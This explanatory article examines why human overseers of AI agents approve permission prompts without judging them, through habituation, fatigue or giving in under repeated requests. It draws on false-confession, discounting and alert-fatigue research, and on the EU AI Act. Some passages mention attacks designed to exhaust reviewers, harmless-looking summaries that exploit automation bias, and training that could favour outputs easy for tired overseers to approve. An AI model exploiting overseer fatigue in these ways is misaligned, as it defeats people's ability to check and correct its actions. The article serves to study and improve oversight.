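# Approving AI requests just to end the exchange: how human oversight gives way to fatigue and pressure

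## What an approval can mean besides agreement

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Most current agents combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with ordinary software that lets the model operate other programs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents this way. Agents make mistakes, and hostile text in a web page or file can redirect them, so many stop before certain actions and wait for a person, called the overseer, to decide. An approval prompt is a message that stops the agent until the overseer allows or refuses a stated action. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined in mid-2026 relied at least part of the time on frequent approval prompts.

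Overseers sometimes approve an action without having judged it acceptable, because they are tired, uncomfortable or in a hurry, and saying yes makes the request go away. This is an attrition-driven approval.

Suppose a developer spends an afternoon using a coding agent to move an old project to a newer version of a library. The agent may read the project's files freely but must ask before it runs most commands. By four o'clock it has made thirty-nine requests, all harmless, such as creating a folder, running the tests or installing a package. The fortieth prompt shows the command `python3 setup.py`. It offers the three answers that *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, Product Talk's guide for non-programmers, describes as typical: yes this once, yes for the rest of the session, and no. The developer clicks yes about a second later.

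The prompt is meant to bring in knowledge that the agent lacks. The developer knows what they meant by the task, which files matter and which changes nobody could undo. Testing before release cannot replace this check, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). The fortieth request needed the check more than it appeared to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses the same command as an example of a prompt that looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

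### Five states of mind behind one click

The tool's log now holds a command, a time and an approval. At least five states of mind could have produced that entry.

The developer may have agreed. If they know the setup script, remember that the new library needs it, and would have run the command themselves, a second is long enough to decide.

People may approve an AI's request because they trust the machine. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output because one believes it is probably right. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had documented this bias in aviation long before the present generation of AI. Such trust can be reasonable. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, review research indicating that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system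 works reliably.

The person approving may have stopped reading the requests some time ago. People pay less attention to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, which is called habituation, and thirty-nine harmless prompts are enough to cause it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle such requests. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests all looked alike.

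The person who approved a request may have been too tired to judge it. The developer reads the line, wonders what the script does, cannot keep the question in mind alongside everything else, and clicks to approve. Another interviewee, who does read requests before deciding, said of the routine, "This really is exhausting."

The approver may also have read the prompt, doubted it and approved it anyway. They recall that the script also overwrites a configuration file, and they suspect that this is a bad time to do that. A release is due at five, and refusing would mean working out an alternative, explaining it to the agent and perhaps facing the same request in another form ten minutes later. Giving in means approving something one has read and doubts because refusing has become too much trouble or too unpleasant. In extreme cases, innocent people have confessed to police so that the questioning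 would stop.

Habituation, exhaustion and giving in all count as attrition-driven approval, because the overseer clicks to clear the prompt without judging the action acceptable. Agreement does not count, and neither does automation bias, because an overseer who trusts the agent does believe the action is acceptable, even if they came to that belief lazily.

| State of mind | Has the overseer read the request? | Do they think the action acceptable? | Attrition-driven? | Would a clearer prompt help? |
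|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Yes | Yes | No | Little need |
| Automation bias | Perhaps | Yes, on the machine's record | No | Sometimes |
| Habituation | No | No view | Yes | Only if it wins back attention |
| Exhaustion | In part | No view | Yes | Somewhat, if it makes judging easier |
| Giving in | Yes | They doubt it | Yes | Hardly |

The table's categories can overlap in a single approval. Laux and Ruschemeier report that psychologists treat automation bias largely as a problem of misplaced attention and count tiredness among its causes, so one approval late in the day may reflect trust, habit and fatigue. The industry term "approval fatigue" also covers several of these states. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability.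 They mostly described habituation, in which users get used to the prompts and approve without scrutiny.

Giving in deserves its own category because better information, the usual remedy for bad approvals, helps users who are confused but not those who give in. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that a permission prompt without context leaves the user essentially guessing, while some tools show every proposed change to a file in full. A developer who had no idea what `python3 setup.py` would do could use a list of the files it was about to alter. A developer who gives in already knows enough to doubt the command. A fuller description might strengthen that doubt and would certainly take longer to read, but this developer wants the exchange to end, so making it easier to refuse would help more.

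The framework that Sterz and colleagues propose makes the same difference visible. On their account an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, meaning that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation they are deciding about;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide for any available course of action and follow it through;
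- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

The paper treats exhaustion and automation bias as separate factors. Exhaustion weakens both self-control and knowledge, while automation bias primarily leaves the overseer knowing too little. Habituation is not on the paper's list, but it plainly damages knowledge in the same way. By contrast, an overseer who gives in has the knowledge and a working "no" button, but their self-control or intention has failed. The paper's nearest example is an overseer who would have to file a report if they overrode the system, cannot think of a good explanation, and so lets the output stand.

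### Responsibility follows the record

The click is logged as human authorisation, whatever the person was thinking. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approving them. If the setup script wipes a directory, anyone who investigates will find that a named person allowed it. They will learn little about what that person thought, because approval is the usual response. Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, according to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite.

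Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as requiring the first three of their conditions: causal power, knowledge and self-control. By that standard, a developer who had stopped reading or was too tired to think bears less responsibility for the particular command than one would assume from the log, though perhaps more for having let themselves reach that state. Responsibility is harder to judge when a developer gave in to pressure. They knew of the danger and could have refused, so in hindsight they look worse than a colleague who never read the prompt. But whether they had self-control in the relevant sense depends on how strong the pressure was, which the log doesn't record.

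An experiment suggests that people in a similar position do not feel the responsibility that the record gives them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with a single selectable action felt less morally responsible than those in every other group. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. The single-action group also chose faster and more accurately, because the AI always left the right action available in the first nine situations. All participants could reject every action throughout, but they did so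 in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers think this was probably because rejecting could not resolve the situation.

None of these participants was worn down by repeated requests, and nothing real was at stake, so the experiment bears on attrition only by analogy, though the analogy is useful. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does nothing, from an option that is real but unattractive. Refusing an approval prompt is at first a real option. If every refusal brings the request back, refusing becomes more like a pseudo-option, and the overseer ends up in nearly the same position as the single-option group, even though the log still records a free choice. Faas and colleagues warn that restricting overseers can, in extreme cases, leave them as scapegoats when something goes wrong.

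A misread approval can also affect later requests. If the developer had clicked "yes for the rest of the session", one tired answer would have approved a whole class of actions in advance. Some permission systems go further and learn from past approvals which requests to let through. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating such approvals as stable preferences, because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline.

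Attackers also have reason to care about these distinctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire the reviewer out and attacks that exploit automation bias by showing the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. A defence against one would not necessarily stop the other.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the most prominent law on the subject, addresses only part of the problem. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard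 or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

Of the four faulty states of mind, the article mentions automation bias but not habituation, exhaustion or pressure to approve. The power to override comes closest to addressing the problem of giving in, but overseers can have that power and still suffer greatly for using it. Laux and Ruschemeier found nothing in the legislative history to explain why the drafters singled out automation bias. They believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Sterz and colleagues think the reference seems out of place, because exhaustion, motivation and other factors would need attention too.

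Article 14 also places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, the company that develops the system. But many causes of poor oversight, including workload and the working environment, lie with the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should include making overseers aware of automation bias. Providers and deployers both affect attrition, because the provider largely decides how often the agent asks for approval and the deployer decides how many hours one person spends answering.

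Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. Every rule in the Act was originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The developer's coding agent would usually fall outside Article 14, since the Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

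### Oversight as something separate from quality

The law does not address most of these states of mind, and Mitchell and colleagues argue in an August 2026 position paper that current practice among companies building agents doesn't either. They say developers judge an agent largely by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as separate from the system's quality. An agent that prompts forty careless approvals in an afternoon can therefore score as well as one that asks three questions its user considers.

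The argument begins with the user's two roles. The developer in the example wants the migration finished but is also supposed to check the agent doing it, so every refusal delays their own work. At each prompt they should judge the action as an expert, keep track of a plan with many steps and foresee side effects, but the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Long use of automation also wears away the skills this requires, or as Mitchell and colleagues put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper takes this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the "irony" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

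The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users respond to them. If a tired overseer's approval counts as a success, training can favour whatever wins approval from tired overseers, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want correct actions that someone has properly examined. The paper presents the loop as a possibility and does not measure it. The evidence for lost skills is also uneven, since some of it comes from users' own accounts and early studies of tasks such as essay writing.

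Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent requests authority to act in the middle of a plan already under way. One could add that people are already adapting, but in the wrong direction. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied, familiarity was the main thing that made them less careful.

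The other objection is that better explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. The authors partly agree, but they point out that users seldom study explanations closely and that explanations can lead people to trust a system too much. They argue that no improvement to the interface fully addresses the fatigue of a long session. They want developers to give the overseer's needs the same priority as the agent's capability. By that standard, the forty prompts would be a defect in the product.

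## When yes ends the questioning and no prolongs it

Much of what psychologists know about giving in comes from research on police interrogation. Suspects who deny a crime face more questions, so confessing brings immediate relief, while any conviction comes months later. The developer who doubted `python3 setup.py` faced a mild version of the same incentives, since approving the command cleared the screen at once and any damage would come later.

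*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a review of research on false confessions (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), describes the Reid technique, the most influential interrogation method in the United States. Its nine steps are designed to make denial more stressful and confession less so. The interrogator asserts that the suspect is guilty, cuts off denials and suggests excuses that make the crime sound forgivable. American police may also present evidence that does not exist. An ordinary approval prompt uses none of these tactics, but it can still make refusing a nuisance and approving a relief.

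### Confessing to get out

In a compliant false confession, a suspect who knows they are innocent confesses to escape the questioning or gain some other immediate benefit. Kassin and Wrightsman introduced the category in 1985. They distinguished it from voluntary false confessions, which people make without police pressure, often to protect the real culprit, and from internalised ones, in which suspects come to believe the accusation. Only the compliant kind resembles giving in at an approval prompt, because the person changes their answer without changing their view of the facts.

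Suspects have confessed just so that they could sleep, make a phone call or go home. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations, each expecting the police to release him afterwards. They retracted their confessions immediately, but courts convicted them, and they were exonerated 13 years later. According to Kassin and colleagues, 13% of the more than 3,600 people in the main American registry of exonerations had confessed, and false confessions played a part in 37% of the 136 cases in a newer European registry. Nobody knows the true rate, because the registries leave out people cleared before trial and innocent people who have not been cleared.

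*European exonerations*, a study of wrongful convictions, links longer and more frequent questioning to greater difficulty in resisting. Researchers usually support this with figures from Drizin and Leo (2004), who collected 125 American confessions that later evidence proved false in *False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*. They could establish the length of only 44 of the interrogations, partly because police had almost never recorded the questioning. (Kassin and colleagues put the number at 47, but the original table adds up to 44.) Of those 44, 37 (84%) lasted more than six hours and 22 lasted more than twelve. The mean was 16.3 hours and the median twelve. Other papers often report the 84% and the 16-hour average as if they covered all 125 cases. Some of the durations come from newspaper reports that Drizin and Leo could not check, and they worried that lawyers sometimes counted all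 the time in custody as questioning.

Even with these reservations, the interrogations in the sample were much longer than routine American ones, more than 90% of which last less than two hours. This does not prove that longer interrogations cause false confessions. Murder cases made up 81% of the sample, and police probably question any murder suspect for longer. When an interrogation ends with a confession, its length also depends partly on how long the suspect held out. And because the sample includes only false confessions, it leaves out innocent people who were questioned for 16 hours and never confessed.

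Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know who is innocent. Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, combined the results of 29 experiments that used mock suspects. Accusatorial questioning, which assumes guilt and presses for an admission, tripled the odds of a false confession compared with simply asking (odds ratio 3.03, 95% confidence interval 1.83 to 5.02). Compared with information-gathering interviews, which rely on rapport and let the suspect give a full account, it multiplied the odds by 4.41 (1.77 to 10.97). It also produced fewer true confessions than information-gathering, although chance could explain that difference.

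Pressing harder therefore produced more admissions but made each one weaker evidence. Most of the participants were American students, and the researchers warn that journals may have favoured positive results. Accusatorial methods include false evidence and implied leniency as well as persistence, so the finding doesn't show how much persistence alone contributes.

### Relief now, cost later

Stephanie Madon and colleagues studied one part of that pressure, the timing of the consequences. Iowa State University's *Iowa State study examines why innocent suspects may confess to a crime* (2011) describes their two experiments. In the first, 81 undergraduates answered questions about criminal and unethical things they might have done. Their answers could lead to a long set of repetitive questions immediately or a meeting with a police officer several weeks later. The students shifted their answers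 to avoid the repetitive questions, admitting misconduct even though they knew this made the police meeting more likely.

The second experiment, with 143 undergraduates, tested whether students simply dislike tedious questions more than they dislike police officers. It swapped the order, so that the police meeting would directly follow the interview and the repetitive questions would come several weeks later. This time the students answered in the way that got them out of meeting the officer. Madon and her co-authors concluded in *Temporal discounting* (2012) that the nearness of a consequence had changed the answers, whatever the consequence was. The title is psychologists' term for giving an outcome less weight the further off it is. Because the students were talking about their real pasts, the experiments show that timing can change what people admit, but not that it makes innocent people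 confess.

Uncertainty, like distance in time, weakens the influence of a later consequence. Yang (2012), in *How uncertain future consequences exacerbate a propensity among suspects…*, asked 209 participants about 20 past behaviours and examined how certain and how remote the later consequence seemed to them. It had less influence on their admissions when it seemed less certain or more remote. Yang thought certainty might matter especially for innocent suspects, who tend to believe their innocence will protect them and so regard punishment as unlikely.

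Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder he did not commit, explained his confession this way: "I thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end." Kassin and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers accused innocent participants of crashing a computer. More of them confessed when they heard that the computer had recorded their keystrokes. The reviewers think participants found it easier to confess because they expected the record to clear them later.

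Overseers could approve a request despite doubts because they expect code review, backups or an undo button to catch or reverse any mistake. Sometimes they are right, and the approval does little harm. It is riskier when the later check is weaker than they assume, or when the person doing that check assumes the overseer has already looked.

### A model of the decision

In 2017 Yueran Yang, Max Guyll and Stephanie Madon combined these findings in the interrogation decision-making model, which Palo Alto University's *To Deny or Confess Guilt* summarises. The model starts from expected utility theory, a standard economic account of choice in which people compare options by what they expect to get from each.

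A suspect begins with the choices they believe they have, such as denying, confessing, staying silent or asking for a lawyer. Each choice leads to several outcomes. Denial might lead to another hour of questions now and a chance of acquittal later. For each outcome the suspect judges how good or bad it would be (its utility) and how likely it is, and then reduces its importance if it lies in the future. In ordinary notation, the value of a choice is

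V = d₁p₁u₁ + d₂p₂u₂ + …

where u is the utility of an outcome, p its probability, and d a weight that is smaller for later outcomes. The suspect takes the choice with the highest total. All of these quantities are the suspect's own estimates and may be badly wrong.

In this model, interrogation tactics work by changing the suspect's estimates. Continued questioning makes the immediate outcome of denial worse. False evidence makes conviction seem likely whatever the suspect says, so denial loses much of its advantage. Excuses for the crime make the punishment seem lighter. Kassin and colleagues report that people who read an interrogation containing such excuses expected a shorter sentence, much as if the detective had promised one.

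In the model, suspects also decide many times during one interrogation, and the result of each decision affects the next. They may tire, or learn that every denial brings another round of questioning. A suspect can therefore deny ten times and confess on the eleventh, even though nobody has offered a new argument.

Direct tests of the model have given mixed results. *To deny or to confess* (Yang, 2016) reports two experiments. The first, with 205 participants, found that the desirability of an immediate outcome had no significant effect on what people admitted. The second, with 158 participants, found a significant effect for the desirability of a later outcome. The first result casts some doubt on the idea that immediate discomfort drives confessions, though the difference in desirability may have been too small to matter. It is compatible with Madon's experiments, which varied when a consequence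 arrived, not how unpleasant it was. Still, the evidence that people discount distant consequences is stronger than the evidence that they respond to modest changes in immediate ones.

### What it costs to hold out: an illustration

A stripped-down version of the same reasoning applies to approvals. It is an illustration with invented numbers, meant to show how the parts interact.

Suppose each refusal costs the overseer t minutes of explanation and delay, and that the request then comes back with probability r. An overseer who keeps refusing pays t once for certain, a second time with probability r, a third time with probability r², and so on. The expected total is

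t + rt + r²t + … = t / (1 − r).

Approving a request takes no more of the overseer's time now, but with probability p the action causes harm that would take H minutes to fix. The expected loss from approving is therefore p × H minutes. The overseer gives later harm only a fraction b of its full weight, so the loss feels like b × p × H minutes. They give in when holding out would take longer than this felt loss.

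Suppose each refusal takes the overseer 2 minutes (t), and approval carries a 1% chance (p) of losing 2,000 minutes (H), which is most of a working week. Approval then loses 20 minutes on average, but the overseer gives that loss only 30% of its weight (b), so it feels like 6. If a refusal is final (r = 0), holding out takes 2 minutes, so the overseer refuses. If four out of five refused requests come back (r = 0.8), holding out takes five refusals and 10 minutes on average, so the same overseer approves the same action, even though their opinion of the danger hasn't changed.

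| Chance that a refused request returns | Average number of refusals | Cost of holding out | What this overseer does | Cheaper choice if later harm had full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 minutes | Refuses | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 minutes | Refuses | Refuse |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 minutes | Gives in | Refuse |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 minutes | Gives in | Approve |

The overseer gives in once r passes two-thirds, where holding out takes 6 minutes. Between two-thirds and 0.9, this is a mistake even by their own estimate of the danger, and a more far-sighted person would refuse. Above 0.9, holding out takes more than the full 20 minutes, so even a perfectly patient overseer who counted only minutes would approve. Telling overseers to think harder about consequences could therefore help between two-thirds and 0.9, but not above 0.9. Making refusals quicker would help in more cases. If each one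 took one minute instead of two, holding out at r = 0.8 would take 5 minutes and this overseer would refuse.

The weight b may also be low because someone else bears the consequences. A suspect who confesses goes to prison himself, whereas an overseer who approves a request saves two minutes of their own time, and the week lost if the approval was wrong may be a customer's or another department's. Yang's experiments with distant and uncertain consequences did not cover harm to other people, so this is a plausible extension of the model.

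The formula does not explain why people sometimes refuse a request twice and approve it the third time. If t, r, p, H and b stay the same, the overseer faces an identical choice each time the request returns, so anyone who would refuse it once would refuse it forever. Something must change between requests, and the loop in the model of Yang, Guyll and Madon suggests what it might be. The overseer may have learned that refusals do not last, which raises their estimate of r. They may have become tired, so that each refusal feels more burdensome or the later harm seems less real. Or, according to a once-popular theory, they may have used up their willpower.

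### Asking a second time

Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, tested the effect of tiredness with a procedure that also included a repeated request. Over several laboratory sessions, they warned 88 Michigan State University students never to press the Escape key, because this would destroy study data. About a week after the first session, the students spent a night in the laboratory, where half slept for eight hours and the other half stayed awake while staff watched.

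In the morning every student read a statement about their time in the laboratory, which included the false claim that they had pressed the Escape key during their first visit. The key's position made an accidental press very unlikely. The researchers asked each student to type their name under the statement to confirm it was accurate. If a student refused, the statement immediately reappeared with fresh encouragement to sign.

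| | Slept (44 students) | Awake all night (44 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 (18%) | 22 (50%) |
| Refused at first, then signed at the second request | 9 of 36 (25%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Signed in total | 17 (39%) | 30 (68%) |

At the first request, the odds of signing were 4.5 times higher among students who had not slept (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.8). Among students who refused the first request, the two groups' signing rates were much closer, at 25% and 36%. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, and the sleepless students who were still refusing were presumably the more stubborn ones.

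The results for rested students are more interesting for approval prompts, because asking again more than doubled the number who signed, from 8 to 17, within moments and without new evidence. A second request may teach people that a refusal will not settle the matter. Some students may also have begun to wonder whether they had pressed the key after all, and it is impossible to tell from a signature which happened. Since everyone who refused got the same second request, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of the added encouragement.

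Sleepiness explained the signatures. Whichever group they were in, students who rated themselves 6 or 7 on a seven-point sleepiness scale had 4.5 times the odds of signing. Sleep loss had a larger effect on students who had given quick, wrong answers to trick arithmetic puzzles a week earlier. Mood did not explain the signatures, and neither did the kind of inattention that habituation produces. Only two students failed a check that they were reading and understanding the materials, and leaving them out did not change the results.

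Frenda and colleagues think that lack of sleep makes people worse at anticipating consequences, restraining impulses and resisting suggestion. In the approval formula, poorer anticipation would mean a lower b. Krizan and Curran (2024) propose another explanation in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*. Tired people want to withdraw and save effort, but repetitive questioning makes that hard, so they may go along with the interrogator to escape. That would mean a higher t.

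Either account could apply to a tired overseer, but Krizan and Curran caution that nobody has established how much fatigue it takes. A whole night without sleep is much more tiring than an afternoon of answering prompts. The students also did not know what would happen to them if they signed, so the experiment cannot show how they would have weighed a serious and obvious penalty.

### Is it a loss of willpower?

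Many theories of interrogation assume ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply and that resisting uses it up. If ego depletion explains why people give in, then an overseer who has resisted all afternoon is less able to resist the fortieth prompt, whatever it contains.

Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, tried to separate the strain of deciding from plain fatigue. In their first experiment, an interviewer asked 154 students about 20 minor misdeeds, such as downloading music illegally. The students fell into three groups:

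- In the interrogation group, every denial brought 32 tedious follow-up questions, and the interviewer warned that many admissions would mean a meeting with a police officer, who did not in fact exist.
- Each student in the matched group sat through the same sequence of tedious questions as a partner in the interrogation group, whatever they answered, and heard nothing about police.
- The control group answered the 20 questions and no others.

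Afterwards the students worked on ten anagrams that, unknown to them, had no solution. They could stop whenever they liked, and the researchers used how long they kept trying as a measure of their remaining self-control. In the second experiment, 486 students answered questions about more serious misconduct, including assault and vandalism. About half did the anagrams before the interview instead of after, to deplete their self-control first.

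| Average minutes spent on the anagrams after the interview | Interrogation | Matched questions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 8.77 | 10.01 | 11.80 |
| Experiment 2 | 8.27 | 10.03 | 10.21 |
| Both combined | 8.47 | 10.02 | 10.85 |

The averages fall in the order the researchers predicted, and a test for a steady trend across the three groups was statistically significant in both experiments (p = 0.025 and p = 0.030). Interrogation also differed significantly from control in both experiments, but not after correcting for multiple comparisons, which raised the p-values to 0.063 and 0.074. No other pair of groups differed significantly in either experiment. The trend tests largely repeat the interrogation–control comparison, because a straight-line trend across three groups of similar size depends almost entirely on the two groups at the ends.

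Combining the experiments made that comparison much firmer (p = 0.001). The comparison between interrogation and matched questions, which isolates decision pressure, was significant only when the researchers excluded students who had suspected the study's purpose (p = 0.036, against 0.082 for everyone). Fatigue from the tedious questions alone never had a significant effect. The data therefore support a joint effect of pressure and fatigue, but the evidence that decision pressure matters by itself is only suggestive, and a separate effect of fatigue remains unproven.

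The attempt to deplete students' willpower beforehand failed. In the interrogation group, those who had already struggled with the anagrams admitted an average of 4.38 misdeeds, against 5.12 among those who had not. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. This comparison came closest to testing whether people with less willpower give in more. The other results concern how long students persisted with an impossible puzzle, which they might have abandoned early because they were annoyed with the experimenter or worried about the police.

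The wider theory has also done badly in large tests. In a 2016 replication by Hagger and colleagues, 23 laboratories put more than 2,000 people through the same depletion procedure and found an average effect close to zero. A 12-laboratory replication published by Dang and colleagues in 2021 found a very small effect. An earlier meta-analysis had supported depletion, and the dispute is partly about whether the laboratory tasks were demanding enough.

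Heemskerk and colleagues take up that point to explain their own null result. They suggest that people save their effort for things that matter, so a worrying interview depletes them but pointless anagrams don't. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after their prediction had failed. It also changes the theory considerably, since people who choose where to put their effort have not simply run out of it.

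People can give in without running out of willpower. The overseer in the illustration approves at r = 0.8 with their willpower intact, because holding out is worse for them than approving seems to be. Nine of the 36 well-slept students who had refused to sign Frenda's statement signed it a moment later, which left little time for their willpower to run out. Tiredness can still matter, by making refusal more unpleasant or later harm less vivid.

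Which explanation is right affects how much breaks can help. If overseers stopped refusing because their willpower ran out, rest would be enough for them to start refusing again. If they approve mainly because refusing prolongs the questioning, they will return from a break to the same prompt and the same reason to approve it. Breaks may still be worthwhile, but these experiments give little reason to rely on them alone.

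### How far the comparison holds

Unlike a suspect whom police keep in a room, an overseer can usually close the laptop, ask a colleague or leave the prompt unanswered while the agent waits. This is the largest difference between the two situations, because much of the pressure in an interrogation comes from confinement. Kassin and colleagues argue that prolonged isolation is itself a deprivation and strengthens the wish to escape. In the decision model, the overseer has the extra choice of putting off an answer, which may have little downside for someone with no deadline.

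However, people don't always use a way out when they have one. American suspects have the right to stay silent and to have a lawyer, yet an estimated 80% or more waive these rights. In one mock-crime experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, 81% of innocent participants signed the waiver, compared with 36% of guilty ones, and most of the innocent said they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. People overseeing an AI agent have a different reason to stay, since the agent is usually doing work for them and they would have to abandon the task to get away from the prompt.

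An interrogator also wants a particular answer and is trained to get it. Most approval prompts aren't designed to get a particular answer, so the odds ratios from accusatorial questioning can't be used to estimate how often overseers give in. But in both settings, people are more likely to give the answer that brings relief when the other answer prolongs the questioning.

A suspect who makes a compliant false confession knows it is false, while an overseer who gives in is only unsure about the request. At the 1% risk in the illustration, 99 out of 100 such approvals would do no harm. Each harmless approval looks like a good decision afterwards, so overseers get little warning that they have made a habit of approving requests they doubt.

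## How frequent warnings lose their effect

Overseers also learn from a long run of harmless requests that prompts are rarely worth reading. The best-studied case comes from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as a recorded allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore or dismiss such warnings when there are many and most are unimportant.

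Overriding a drug alert is like approving an agent's request, since one click removes the interruption and lets the action go ahead. But an overseer judges an action that the agent chose, whereas the doctor chose the drug and may have had a good reason for it before the alert appeared.

### Overriding an alert can be the right decision

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) still cites that range. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-drug interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), which is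 within that range.

Many of these overrides are correct. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, most of which had pharmacists or physicians check a sample of overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. The share they judged appropriate ran from 29.4% to 100%. It varied greatly even within one study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes:

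| Type of alert | Doctors overrode | Reviewers judged the override appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney ones. An override rate is therefore a very poor measure of people's judgment. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often, and found that even these were appropriate 68.2% of the time. Some of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to serious harm, including sharp falls in blood pressure.

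Researchers have been slow to distinguish fatigue from sound judgement when people override alerts. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation when people override every type of alert at a similar rate, because they seem to be ignoring what the alerts are about.

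*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that clinicians at one institution received 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, about 11 for each patient concerned, and overrode 98.9% of them. Even when the recorded reaction was life-threatening, they overrode 98.5% of the alerts. This looks like fatigue but doesn't prove it, because an allergy record can be wrong or out of date whether the reaction it lists is mild or severe.

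### Too many alerts, or too few worth reading

One explanation of alert fatigue is that clinicians have too much to do and see the same alerts too often. Another is that most alerts have so little value that dismissing them is a sensible habit, though it occasionally leads to mistakes. Ancker and colleagues tested several versions of these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

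Clinicians with heavier workloads, measured by patients seen or appointments in a year, were no less likely to accept an alert. But annual totals cannot show whether a clinician becomes more careless towards the end of a long day.

With each additional reminder in an appointment, the likelihood that a clinician would accept any given one fell by 30%. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For every five percentage point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, acceptance fell by 10%. Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a fall.

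The finding on repetition also supports the second explanation, since a repeated alert usually contains nothing new. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 87.9% of its repeats, and 99.9% for drug alerts. Some no doubt dismissed the alert by reflex, but others had presumably thought about it the first time and saw no reason to think again. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) likewise found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already taken the drug.

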